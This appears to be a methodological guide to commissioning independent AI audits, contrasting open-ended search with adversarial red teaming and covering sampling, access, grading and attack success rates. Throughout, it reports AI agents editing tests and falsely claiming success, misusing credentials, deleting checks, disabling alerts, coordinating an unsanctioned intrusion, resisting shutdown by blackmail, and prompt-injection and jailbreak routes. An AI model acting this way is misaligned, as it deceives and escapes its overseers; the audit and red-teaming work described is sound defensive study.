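# How to Task an Independent AI Audit: Open-Ended Search or Adversarial Red Teaming

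## What an independent AI audit is, and the two ways to brief the auditor

In an independent AI audit, an outside auditor examines an AI system, or the company that builds it (the developer), and reaches a reasoned finding. Customers, insurers and regulators care about the result because they otherwise have little information beyond what the developer chooses to publish.

Every audit starts from a brief, which is a set of written instructions on what the auditor should look for and how. In an open-ended search, the auditor looks for any important flaw and decides where to look. In adversarial red teaming, a dedicated tester tries to make the system fail at a stated target, as an opponent would. In both cases, a flaw is a behaviour or weakness of the system, or a gap in the developer's safety practice, that could lead to harm.

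People in the field use "audit" and "red teaming" inconsistently. Miranda Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, recalled that when she started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, one of the first questions people asked her was what an audit is. "Red teaming" causes at least as much confusion. Some people use it to mean a broad hunt for unforeseen risks, which is open-ended search under another name, while others mean an attack on one known weakness. A client who writes "red-team the model" into a contract may get either.

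### Audits, in-house tests and benchmarks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then vouches that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. A "frontier AI audit" also requires deep access to information the developer does not publish, and the paper says this practice did not yet exist in December 2025. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the paper also counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, among the first audits at the lowest of its four proposed assurance levels. METR had reviewed a report on sabotage risk written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

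Developers also test their own systems, usually with far better knowledge of them than an outsider has, but in-house testing lacks independence. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the tendency of a close team to keep its doubts to itself, and to a conflict of interest, since a company in a hurry to release has reason to press its safety staff for a narrower test or an early sign-off. An outsider does not share the team's assumptions and, if the contract is sound, has no stake in the release date.

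A public benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on any model they can query. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but the tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, and the score covers only what the benchmark's makers thought to include. The score also can't show whether the developer ignored a warning from its own engineers. An audit can examine the company's conduct as well as the model's behavior, and Brundage and colleagues think it should, because risk also arises from security, governance and the way a company uses its models internally.

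NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives one estimate of a few dozen auditing organisations worldwide. Besides METR, the prominent ones include Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend); SecureBio, which covers biological risks; the UK AI Security Institute; and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026.

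### One coding agent, three briefs

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent next month. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and installing software packages. It has permission to work inside one project folder, its workspace, and to contact a short list of internet addresses. The developer's engineers have used the agent for two months, and the developer has kept a record of every session.

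An auditor with a brief for open-ended search receives those records and an account on the system, but no target. Reading through the sessions, the auditor notices that when the agent repeatedly fails a software test, it sometimes edits the test so that it passes and then reports the job as done. The auditor is free to follow this up, and gives the agent tasks that have no honest solution to see how often it does this and whether it also tampers with other kinds of check. The auditor may also find that an engineer complained about the same behavior and no manager ever answered, which is a flaw in the developer's practice. The audit produces a list of problems, including some that no one anticipated. Its weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. A short list may mean that the agent is sound or that the auditor looked in the wrong place.

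A red-team tester is instead told to make the agent leave its workspace. The brief defines success in advance, for example as a file written outside the project folder or a connection to an address not on the list. The tester might hide an instruction in a document the agent will read as part of its work, wear down its refusals over a long conversation, or look for a case where two of its rules conflict. The result is much easier to state, because the tester reports whether the agent got out, by what route, and in how many attempts. But a tester who sticks to this brief could work for weeks without learning that the agent tampers with tests, because the tampering happens inside the workspace.

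The third common brief is claim verification, in which the auditor checks a written claim by the developer. Suppose the release documents state that the agent left its workspace in none of 2,000 internal test sessions. The auditor reruns a sample of the sessions and confirms that the logging software would have recorded an escape. A good auditor also considers whether the claim matters. If none of the tasks gave the agent any reason to leave, the claim can be accurate and still provide almost no evidence of safety.

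Most real audits mix these briefs. Brundage and colleagues note that verifying a developer's claims has limited value when the company makes only trivial claims or none, so they want auditors to evaluate systems and practices against outside standards as well. An open-ended search produces suspicions that someone then has to stress-test. OpenAI combined the two briefs when it commissioned red teamers for GPT-4o. Bogen (2025) reports in *Assessing AI* that OpenAI asked them to explore the model's capabilities, look for novel risks, and stress-test the fixes for problems it already knew about.

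The mixture can vary widely, as two engagements from autumn 2026 show. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, a task close to pure claim verification. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, combines model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

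### The industry's three purposes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by what they do for the developer. One category, confirmation, examines whether the developer's own assessments were sound. An assessor may rerun the tests, review whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or follow the full reasoning from test results to the release decision. This is a fairly thorough form of claim verification. The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. A review of test design, for instance, cannot catch errors in how the developer ran the test.

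Robustness means testing the model's safety by methods other than the developer's own. Under robustness, the Forum lists open-ended assessment and adversarial testing as separate activities, each with its own requirements and limitations, so developers themselves recognise the distinction between the two briefs. However, the Forum's "open-ended assessment" is broader than open-ended search, in which the auditor chooses both the question and the method. It also includes assessments where the question is fixed and the assessor chooses only the method, such as METR's set of tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself.

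The remaining purpose is supplementation, which gives the developer's internal testing extra expertise or staff, such as a biologist who helps design an evaluation. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding to what the developer can do. The work may be valuable, but without a separate finding it is hard to see it as an independent audit, and a client should be wary of a developer that presents it as one.

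The Forum says developers may combine the purposes. It suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous level of capability, but that a model near or past one might also warrant robustness testing.

### Breadth and independence

Bogen's *Assessing AI* classifies audits differently, by scope of inquiry and by the auditor's degree of independence. Scope runs from broad to narrow in four bands: exploratory (any harm, with no fixed list), structured (a defined list of harms), focused (one harm, by whatever methods suit it) and specific (one harm or requirement, against a set measure). She divides independence into low, medium and high, depending on how much the audited organisation controls which systems the auditor sees, what the auditor may ask, and what becomes public.

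On the scope dimension, open-ended search is exploratory. Claim verification is mostly specific, and one of Bogen's examples of a specific inquiry is checking a company's assertion about its data practices. Adversarial red teaming with a stated target fits best under focused, but moves towards specific if the brief also prescribes the attacks and the scoring. None of the briefs has a fixed place on the independence dimension, which depends on who the auditor is and on the contract.

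The breadth of an inquiry doesn't determine its independence, as Bogen's examples show. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools but has the auditor measure only one kind of bias, so the audit is fairly independent but very narrow. When a company's own staff explore a new model before release, the inquiry is very broad but hardly independent.

The same holds for the coding agent. A tester asked to get the agent out of its workspace has one target but can try many routes, including the package installer, the documents the agent reads and the customer who clicks "approve". Suppose instead that the developer hires a contractor for an open-ended search, supplies 300 sessions that its own staff selected, and keeps the right to approve the report. The contractor can look for any kind of problem, but only in those sessions.

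An auditor's dependence on the company probably harms an open-ended search more than an attack on a stated target. A reader of the report can at least see whether the auditor attempted a stated target, but has no list to show what an open-ended search left out. Bogen warns that the flexibility of exploratory work lets institutions avoid the topics that implicate their products most directly. But complete independence also has a drawback, which she pointed out in her talk: people with no relationship to a company often lack the technical access they need to check anything in depth.

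### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn under any brief depends on what the developer gives them access to. The argument that queries alone are not enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), and the field still uses that paper's categories of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible with the coding agent |
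|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Trial tasks, hand-written attacks, and automated attacks that need only the agent's replies |
| Limited internals ("grey-box") | For example, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Attacks that exploit how close the agent came to a forbidden command |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's weights (the numbers that training has set), its internal computations, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of its inner workings, and a search for dormant abilities |
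| Surrounding information ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, documents and internal test results | Tracing the test-editing habit to a decision made in training, and choosing better probes |

Access to documents, in the last row, is separate from the levels of model access above it, since an auditor can have either without the other. Brundage and colleagues extend this category beyond technical papers to board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff.

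Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a small fraction of them, so the result depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter, and rare failures can be missed. The auditor also cannot study parts of the system separately. If the coding agent refuses to leave its workspace, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and queries alone may not show which. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

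*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about the actual system and how it would behave in practice. Queries also work whatever the system's internal design, and they avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, since query access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

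Which of them matters more depends on the brief and the result. If a tester gets the coding agent out of its workspace using only typed requests, access to the weights would not make the finding more convincing. If the tester fails, someone with stronger tools might still have succeeded. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues argue that a system that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has faced only queries.

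Open-ended search depends more on records than red teaming does. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough for an open-ended assessment, and it wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. That is reasonable if the assessor plans to design their own tests. But an auditor with only that access would not have found the unanswered complaint about the coding agent, and might not have found the test-editing, which was first noticed in sessions of ordinary work. Records of ordinary work have another advantage now that, as NPR reports, evaluators worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

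According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary user's access. Government institutes and a few others had seen more, including internal documentation and models' written reasoning. The deepest access on public record is more recent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like that of the company's own employees.

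## How to run an open-ended search for flaws

An open-ended search begins with records, such as session logs, the model's written reasoning, incident reports, and messages between staff, because the auditor has no specific target. The order of the later steps also matters, because an auditor who settles on a theory on the first day will probably spend the rest of the week collecting support for it.

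### Choosing the records

The auditor should first ask for an index of everything that exists, then choose what to examine from it. For the coding agent, that means a list of every session in the two months of use, with dates, users and lengths. If the developer chooses instead, its selection rule shapes the findings, even when everyone acts in good faith.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they first worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way will consist mostly of attackers' transcripts, so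 it can't show what share of the agents joined the attack or what the others were doing. After the investigators noted gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which included any agent from the test whose transcript mentioned the message board the agents used to talk to each other.

The auditor also needs a way to notice missing records. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they judged that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. The same check works wherever two sets of records should agree. For example, an auditor of the coding agent could compare the session logs with the bill for computing time.

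### Drawing two samples

Few auditors can read everything, so the next step is to draw a random sample and a sample of unusual cases, and to keep the two separate.

The random sample gives rates. If a flaw occurs in a share p of all sessions, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 sessions, the auditor has about a 95% chance of meeting a flaw that occurs in one session in a hundred, but only about a 26% chance of meeting one that occurs in one session in a thousand. (Meeting a flaw is also no guarantee of noticing it.)

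The auditor includes the unusual cases to catch rare flaws. For the coding agent, these might be the longest sessions, the ones with the most failed attempts, and the ones that ended abruptly or drew a complaint. They can't be used to estimate how common a flaw is, because the auditor picked them for being odd, but they can reveal flaws that nobody would think to test for. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese news summary, describes an example from OpenAI's internal use. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notices and disabled a security alert.

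### From observation to confirmed flaw

While reading, the auditor should log what happened and hold off on interpreting it. "Changed the test file after the fourth failed run, then told the user that all tests pass" is a good entry, but "Deceptive" is a poor one because a later reader can't tell from it what the agent did. Early interpretations are often wrong in basic ways. Wijk and colleagues kept seeing the term "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name.

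The auditor should log entries for a good while before grouping them into candidate flaws. Each candidate needs a definition precise enough for a stranger to apply, because the definition can change the result more than the data do. When Wijk and colleagues counted agents that showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, they found at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under earlier, looser criteria.

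The next step is to test each suspected flaw with new probes. If the auditor suspects that the coding agent edits tests when it has no honest way to pass them, the auditor should write new pairs of tasks that are identical except that only one task in each pair is solvable. If the agent edits the tests equally often in both, the lack of an honest solution isn't the cause, and the auditor needs another explanation. Researchers often skip this step. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported in 2025 on a critique by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

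A second person then has to confirm the flaw by labeling the cases alone, using the definition and the raw records without seeing the first auditor's verdict. If the two often disagree, the definition is probably at fault, and the candidate flaw goes back for another round.

### When to stop

The auditor should write down the stopping rule before reading any records. One workable rule is to stop after 40 hours without finding a new kind of flaw, with a minimum amount of reading for each type of record and a hard limit on total hours. The rule should also define "new kind", because a tired auditor could otherwise classify a new kind of flaw as one already found.

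The Good–Turing estimate helps to check whether the search is stopping too early. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If three kinds have each turned up only once in 60 logged observations, the chance is about 3/60, or 5%. The estimate assumes that the auditor keeps drawing at random from the same records, so it doesn't apply to records the auditor hasn't received.

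The time allowed for the search should therefore start over when new records arrive. The investigators' first visit to OpenAI lasted two days and was meant to be the only one. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

### Search by AI agents

Records cover only what a system has already done. To find out what it might do in other situations, auditors and developers increasingly let AI agents run part of the search. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is the best-known example. A person writes seed instructions that each briefly describe a situation to explore, such as "the coding agent can't pass the tests and the release is tonight". An auditing model acts out the situation by playing the user, inventing tools for the tested model to call and making up their results. It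 presses further where something looks promising. A scoring model then rates the finished transcripts for signs of trouble, and people read the ones it flags.

OpenAI uses a related method in which agents try to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists this as one of the company's three measurement approaches, beside fixed tests and observation of real use. According to HeadTopics, these agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting verification checks that blocked them, and making up substitute data without telling the user. OpenAI accepts that the method can't show how often such things happen in real use.

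The seeds can turn this kind of search into a checklist without anyone intending it. People write seeds about the problems they already worry about. The auditing model may improvise a great deal around each seed, but it always starts from that worry, and the scoring model has its own list of things to look for. A thousand varied transcripts can look like a broad search when they come from only thirty questions. The findings that HeadTopics describes fit within the categories of OpenAI's fixed tests, which already cover exceeding permissions and misleading users. This overlap may not be a sign of a narrow search, since OpenAI often writes a fixed test after it has found a failure some other way. Still, an outside auditor who borrowed the developer's seeds would mostly be repeating the developer's work.

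An auditor can take some seeds from randomly drawn sessions, without a theory about what might be wrong. The person who writes the rest shouldn't see the developer's list of known problems before writing them. The scoring model needs a category for anything strange that fits nowhere else, and someone should read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

A model may also recognise a simulated scene as a test and behave better in it. However, OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Simulations can therefore overstate a problem as well as understate it, so auditors should compare any candidate flaw from an automated search with the ordinary records.

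### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July attack is the fullest public example of outsiders searching a developer's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16, 2026. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they value at roughly $400,000. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets.

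The investigators could look anywhere in the material they had, but they had agreed in advance to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period, from June 26 to July 13.

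The records changed the public account of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published in July, described agents that broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, but did not explain how they worked together. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. They also found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

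The motive was also different. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the proof directly, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the generated proof and passed.

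The agreement did not cover much of what a reader might want to know. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, although OpenAI had publicly reported both. They also could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

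That last exclusion matters for an open-ended search, which is supposed to cover the developer's practice as well as the model. According to the report's timeline, heavy use by agents took down OpenAI's internal software repository on July 4. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, then approved a restart on July 7. By the following evening, agents had set up the new board. An auditor with an open-ended brief would have asked who approved the restart and on what evidence.

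The probing step was missing too. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, including, it says, for its own researchers. Their explanation is that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds but joined in because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. That explanation rests on reading the agents' reasoning, and no new experiment on that model has tested it.

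### What the redaction statement covers

Critics said the August report was not fully independent because OpenAI could remove any non-public information and could decline to invite the investigators back. OpenAI did withhold some quantities and some details of how the research model was trained and used. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, though the investigators paraphrased some of the omitted snippets. The investigators also edited structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced their judgment while drafting.

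However, the report states at the front that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators also stand by their substantive claims. METR now includes such statements in other work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but made no redactions.

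The statement is useful because three named people would lose credibility if it proved false. But it covers only what they learned and left out, and it depends on their view of what was important. It can't cover the transcripts from the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which the three people never saw. The objection about redaction is fair, but the agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did.

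### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a much broader search earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The report looks at each company and its internal use of AI, whereas most outside evaluations look at one model around its release.

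Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests and published sources. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on what non-public information it could disclose, and wrote the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve the text.

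METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. For means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. For motive, the main evidence was a set of incidents, 44 according to The Decoder, in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Some came from published documents, some from private reports by the companies, and some from agents that cheated in METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it did to conceal this. This is a good way to group observations because auditors don't have to decide early what kind of flaw each incident represents.

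METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

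The weak point is again selection. METR let companies withdraw unannounced at any time before they approved the disclosures, so a company with something to hide could have dropped out without readers knowing. The private incidents were those that companies had noticed and chosen to share. METR also admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report is therefore stronger evidence that certain behaviours occur than of how common they are or which company has more of them.

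### METR's proposal for a wider survey

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to close some of these gaps. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would log every serious case in which an agent acted against their intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish how broad the misbehaviour was: which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

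This requires far more access than the August team had. Investigators would run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would interview staff, read complete transcripts, and use automated classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For the most thorough work, METR suggests retraining with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour goes away. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could provide basic facts sooner.

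The count in the training data is the most useful part for an open-ended search, because it would give a rate rather than a single episode. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, proposes a similar measure of how often a model misbehaves, which companies could track from one model to the next. The post concedes that a good score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous behaviour. METR was planning regular surveys before the July attack. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described periodic assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a public picture of the industry. METR tentatively planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report exercise in late 2026.

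### Signs that a search is going wrong

A client can spot some failures before the final report arrives. One is that every finding was already on the developer's list of known problems, which suggests that the developer's documents, staff or seeds steered the search. Some overlap is reassuring because it shows that the auditor can find real flaws without help. To check the overlap, the client can have the developer give its list to a third person before the work begins, then compare it with the auditor's findings at the end.

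Another warning concerns striking stories reported without rates. The best-known is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer points out that most of the coverage left out how hard the researchers had worked for that result, closing off the model's other options and trying repeatedly. The researchers defended the experiment as a demonstration of what a model might do under particular conditions. That is reasonable, but an auditor also has to report how often the behaviour occurs, and compared with what. Collections of incidents don't show frequency either. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected model behaviour and warned readers not to take them as evidence of frequency (Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). An auditor who finds a story like this in the unusual cases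 should go back to the random sample and count similar cases, even if there are none.

The last sign is that there are more records than people can read. Many of the transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved. These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data behind a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to favor the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

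The investigators disclosed all this, and they are surely right that they could not have covered the material in six days without AI. But a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person. An auditor who relies on AI readers should use models from more than one developer, mix in transcripts with known flaws to measure how many the readers miss, and have people check a random share of the transcripts the readers passed as unremarkable. If the miss rate is high, the auditor should cut the sample down to what people can read.

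## How to run an adversarial red-team test

Most of the decisions in a red-team test come before the first attack, and the client should get them in writing. If the tester worked out what counts as a flaw along the way, as an auditor does in an open-ended search, they could call almost anything a success.

### The opponent and the target

The brief should first describe who the opponent is, what they know, and which parts of the system they can reach. For the coding agent, the opponent might be a stranger who can publish a software package, a customer with an ordinary account, or a former employee who has read the agent's confidential instructions. This choice can greatly change the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Attacks typed directly into a chat with an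 agent succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for attacks that reached the agent through outside data. A test limited to hostile customers typing into the chat would have missed the more successful type of attack.

The brief must also name the system under attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond testing the model alone. Many evaluations used to fall short of this because, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), they treated models like chatbots. For the coding agent, the target should be the version customers will get, including the model and its tools, filters and permissions.

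The next step is to define the failure that counts as success for the tester. The definition should be specific enough that two strangers would apply it the same way, such as "a file written outside the project folder" rather than "unsafe behaviour". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a loose definition can spoil a large study. Chu and colleagues had compiled 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

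### Rules of engagement and isolation

The rules of engagement list what the tester may touch, when the tester must stop, and whom to call if something goes wrong. They should also cover flaws outside the target. A tester who notices the coding agent editing its own tests should report this, even though the finding doesn't count towards the result.

The tester works on an isolated copy of the system, with invented customer data and passwords that open nothing real, so that a successful attack harms nobody. Isolation matters more when the attackers are AI agents, which may take any route that the rules and the network leave open. In August 2026, OpenAI described a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve hidden text. The agents had access to the open internet but no instructions on how they could and couldn't use it.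 While looking for a way in, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, one of which used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. The Institute said the missing instructions may have contributed.

Written rules alone probably won't keep AI attackers within bounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July knew the attack was out of bounds. An auditor who uses AI attackers should state the limits in the attackers' instructions and also block the forbidden routes in the network.

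### Effort and the log

The client and the auditor should then agree on the tester's hours, the number of attempts at each target, and the computing budget. They also need to define an attempt, which could be a single message, a whole conversation, or a fresh session with the agent's memory cleared. The same work could count as a hundred attempts under one definition and three under another.

During the test, the tester logs every attempt, including the failures. Each entry needs the time, the tester, the exact version and settings of the system, the full exchange, and the verdict. Logging is tedious and people tend to save only the successes, but nobody can reconstruct the failures later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

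### Why a success rate needs the number of attempts

The formula for finding a rare flaw in a random sample also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Readers can't tell from a report that the attack "worked" whether the test made one attempt or 392.

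Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 responses to each harmful request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the established method had only one. The new method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two rates. They liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

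On one small Llama 2 model, Chu and colleagues found that 31% of their harmful requests succeeded on a single try with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues later made the same plain requests 50 times each, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attack methods had scored 88%. The two groups used different automated graders, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but repeated tries may explain much of the success credited to the attack methods.

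Even a correct rate per attempt can mislead. Imagine one system that always gives in to 20% of harmful requests and never to the rest, and another that gives in to every request 20% of the time. Both have a success rate of 20% on the first try. After 50 tries, the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. For this reason a report should give the rate at several levels of effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* does this for a set of attacks saved from the contest. One attempt was enough to make the tested models break policy in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and with ten attempts most models were close to 100%. (These attacks had already worked in the contest, so an opponent starting from nothing would need longer.)

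A press release about the contest could accurately report a success rate of about 3.4%, 12.7% or 100% for the same month of attacks, depending on the denominator. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times, which is about 3.4%. The paper's overall rate is 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. The rate is 100% when counted by pairs of model and target behaviour, because every model failed on every behaviour at least once.

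### Grading the results

Someone other than the attacker should decide whether an attempt met the definition of success and how serious the failure is. An attacker who has spent days on one route will tend to think the result is important, and may have a prize or a reputation at stake. The grader should use the log and the written definition, without knowing who made the attempt.

Severity can be hard to judge, even for specialists. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new weaknesses and at first thought them useless to an attacker. They later combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer for that session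 and impersonated the user on other websites. If a report had left out the two weaknesses as harmless, it would have omitted the most important finding. Minor flaws should therefore stay in the report with a low grade, which the grader should be able to raise later.

When there are too many attempts for people to grade, auditors use an automated grader, whose errors can make equally safe systems look different. The expected reported success rate for attacks is the true success rate times the share of real failures the grader catches, plus the rate of safe responses times the share it wrongly flags. For example, two systems might both fail half the time. If the grader catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, the reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, the reported rate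 is 46%. The second system looks safer, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which automated graders often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Auditors can correct for such errors by having people regrade a random sample for each system and each type of attack.

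In the Gray Swan contest, an automated grader judged each attempt first, and experts from the government institutes settled appeals. This was a sensible way to handle 1.8 million attempts, but contestants had little reason to appeal when the grader wrongly credited them with a success, so most of the remaining errors may be false successes. The organisers used a stricter automated grader when they later chose attacks to keep as a benchmark.

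### Retesting after the fix

After the developer fixes a flaw, the tester should repeat the original attack at least as many times as before. If the attack succeeded once in 200 tries before the fix, ten failed tries afterwards are little evidence that the fix worked. The tester should then try variations, because a fix may block only the exact attack in the report, and confirm that the system still does its normal work. The developer's other models need the same check, because models from the same company tended to share weaknesses in the Gray Swan contest. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also often worked on weaker ones.

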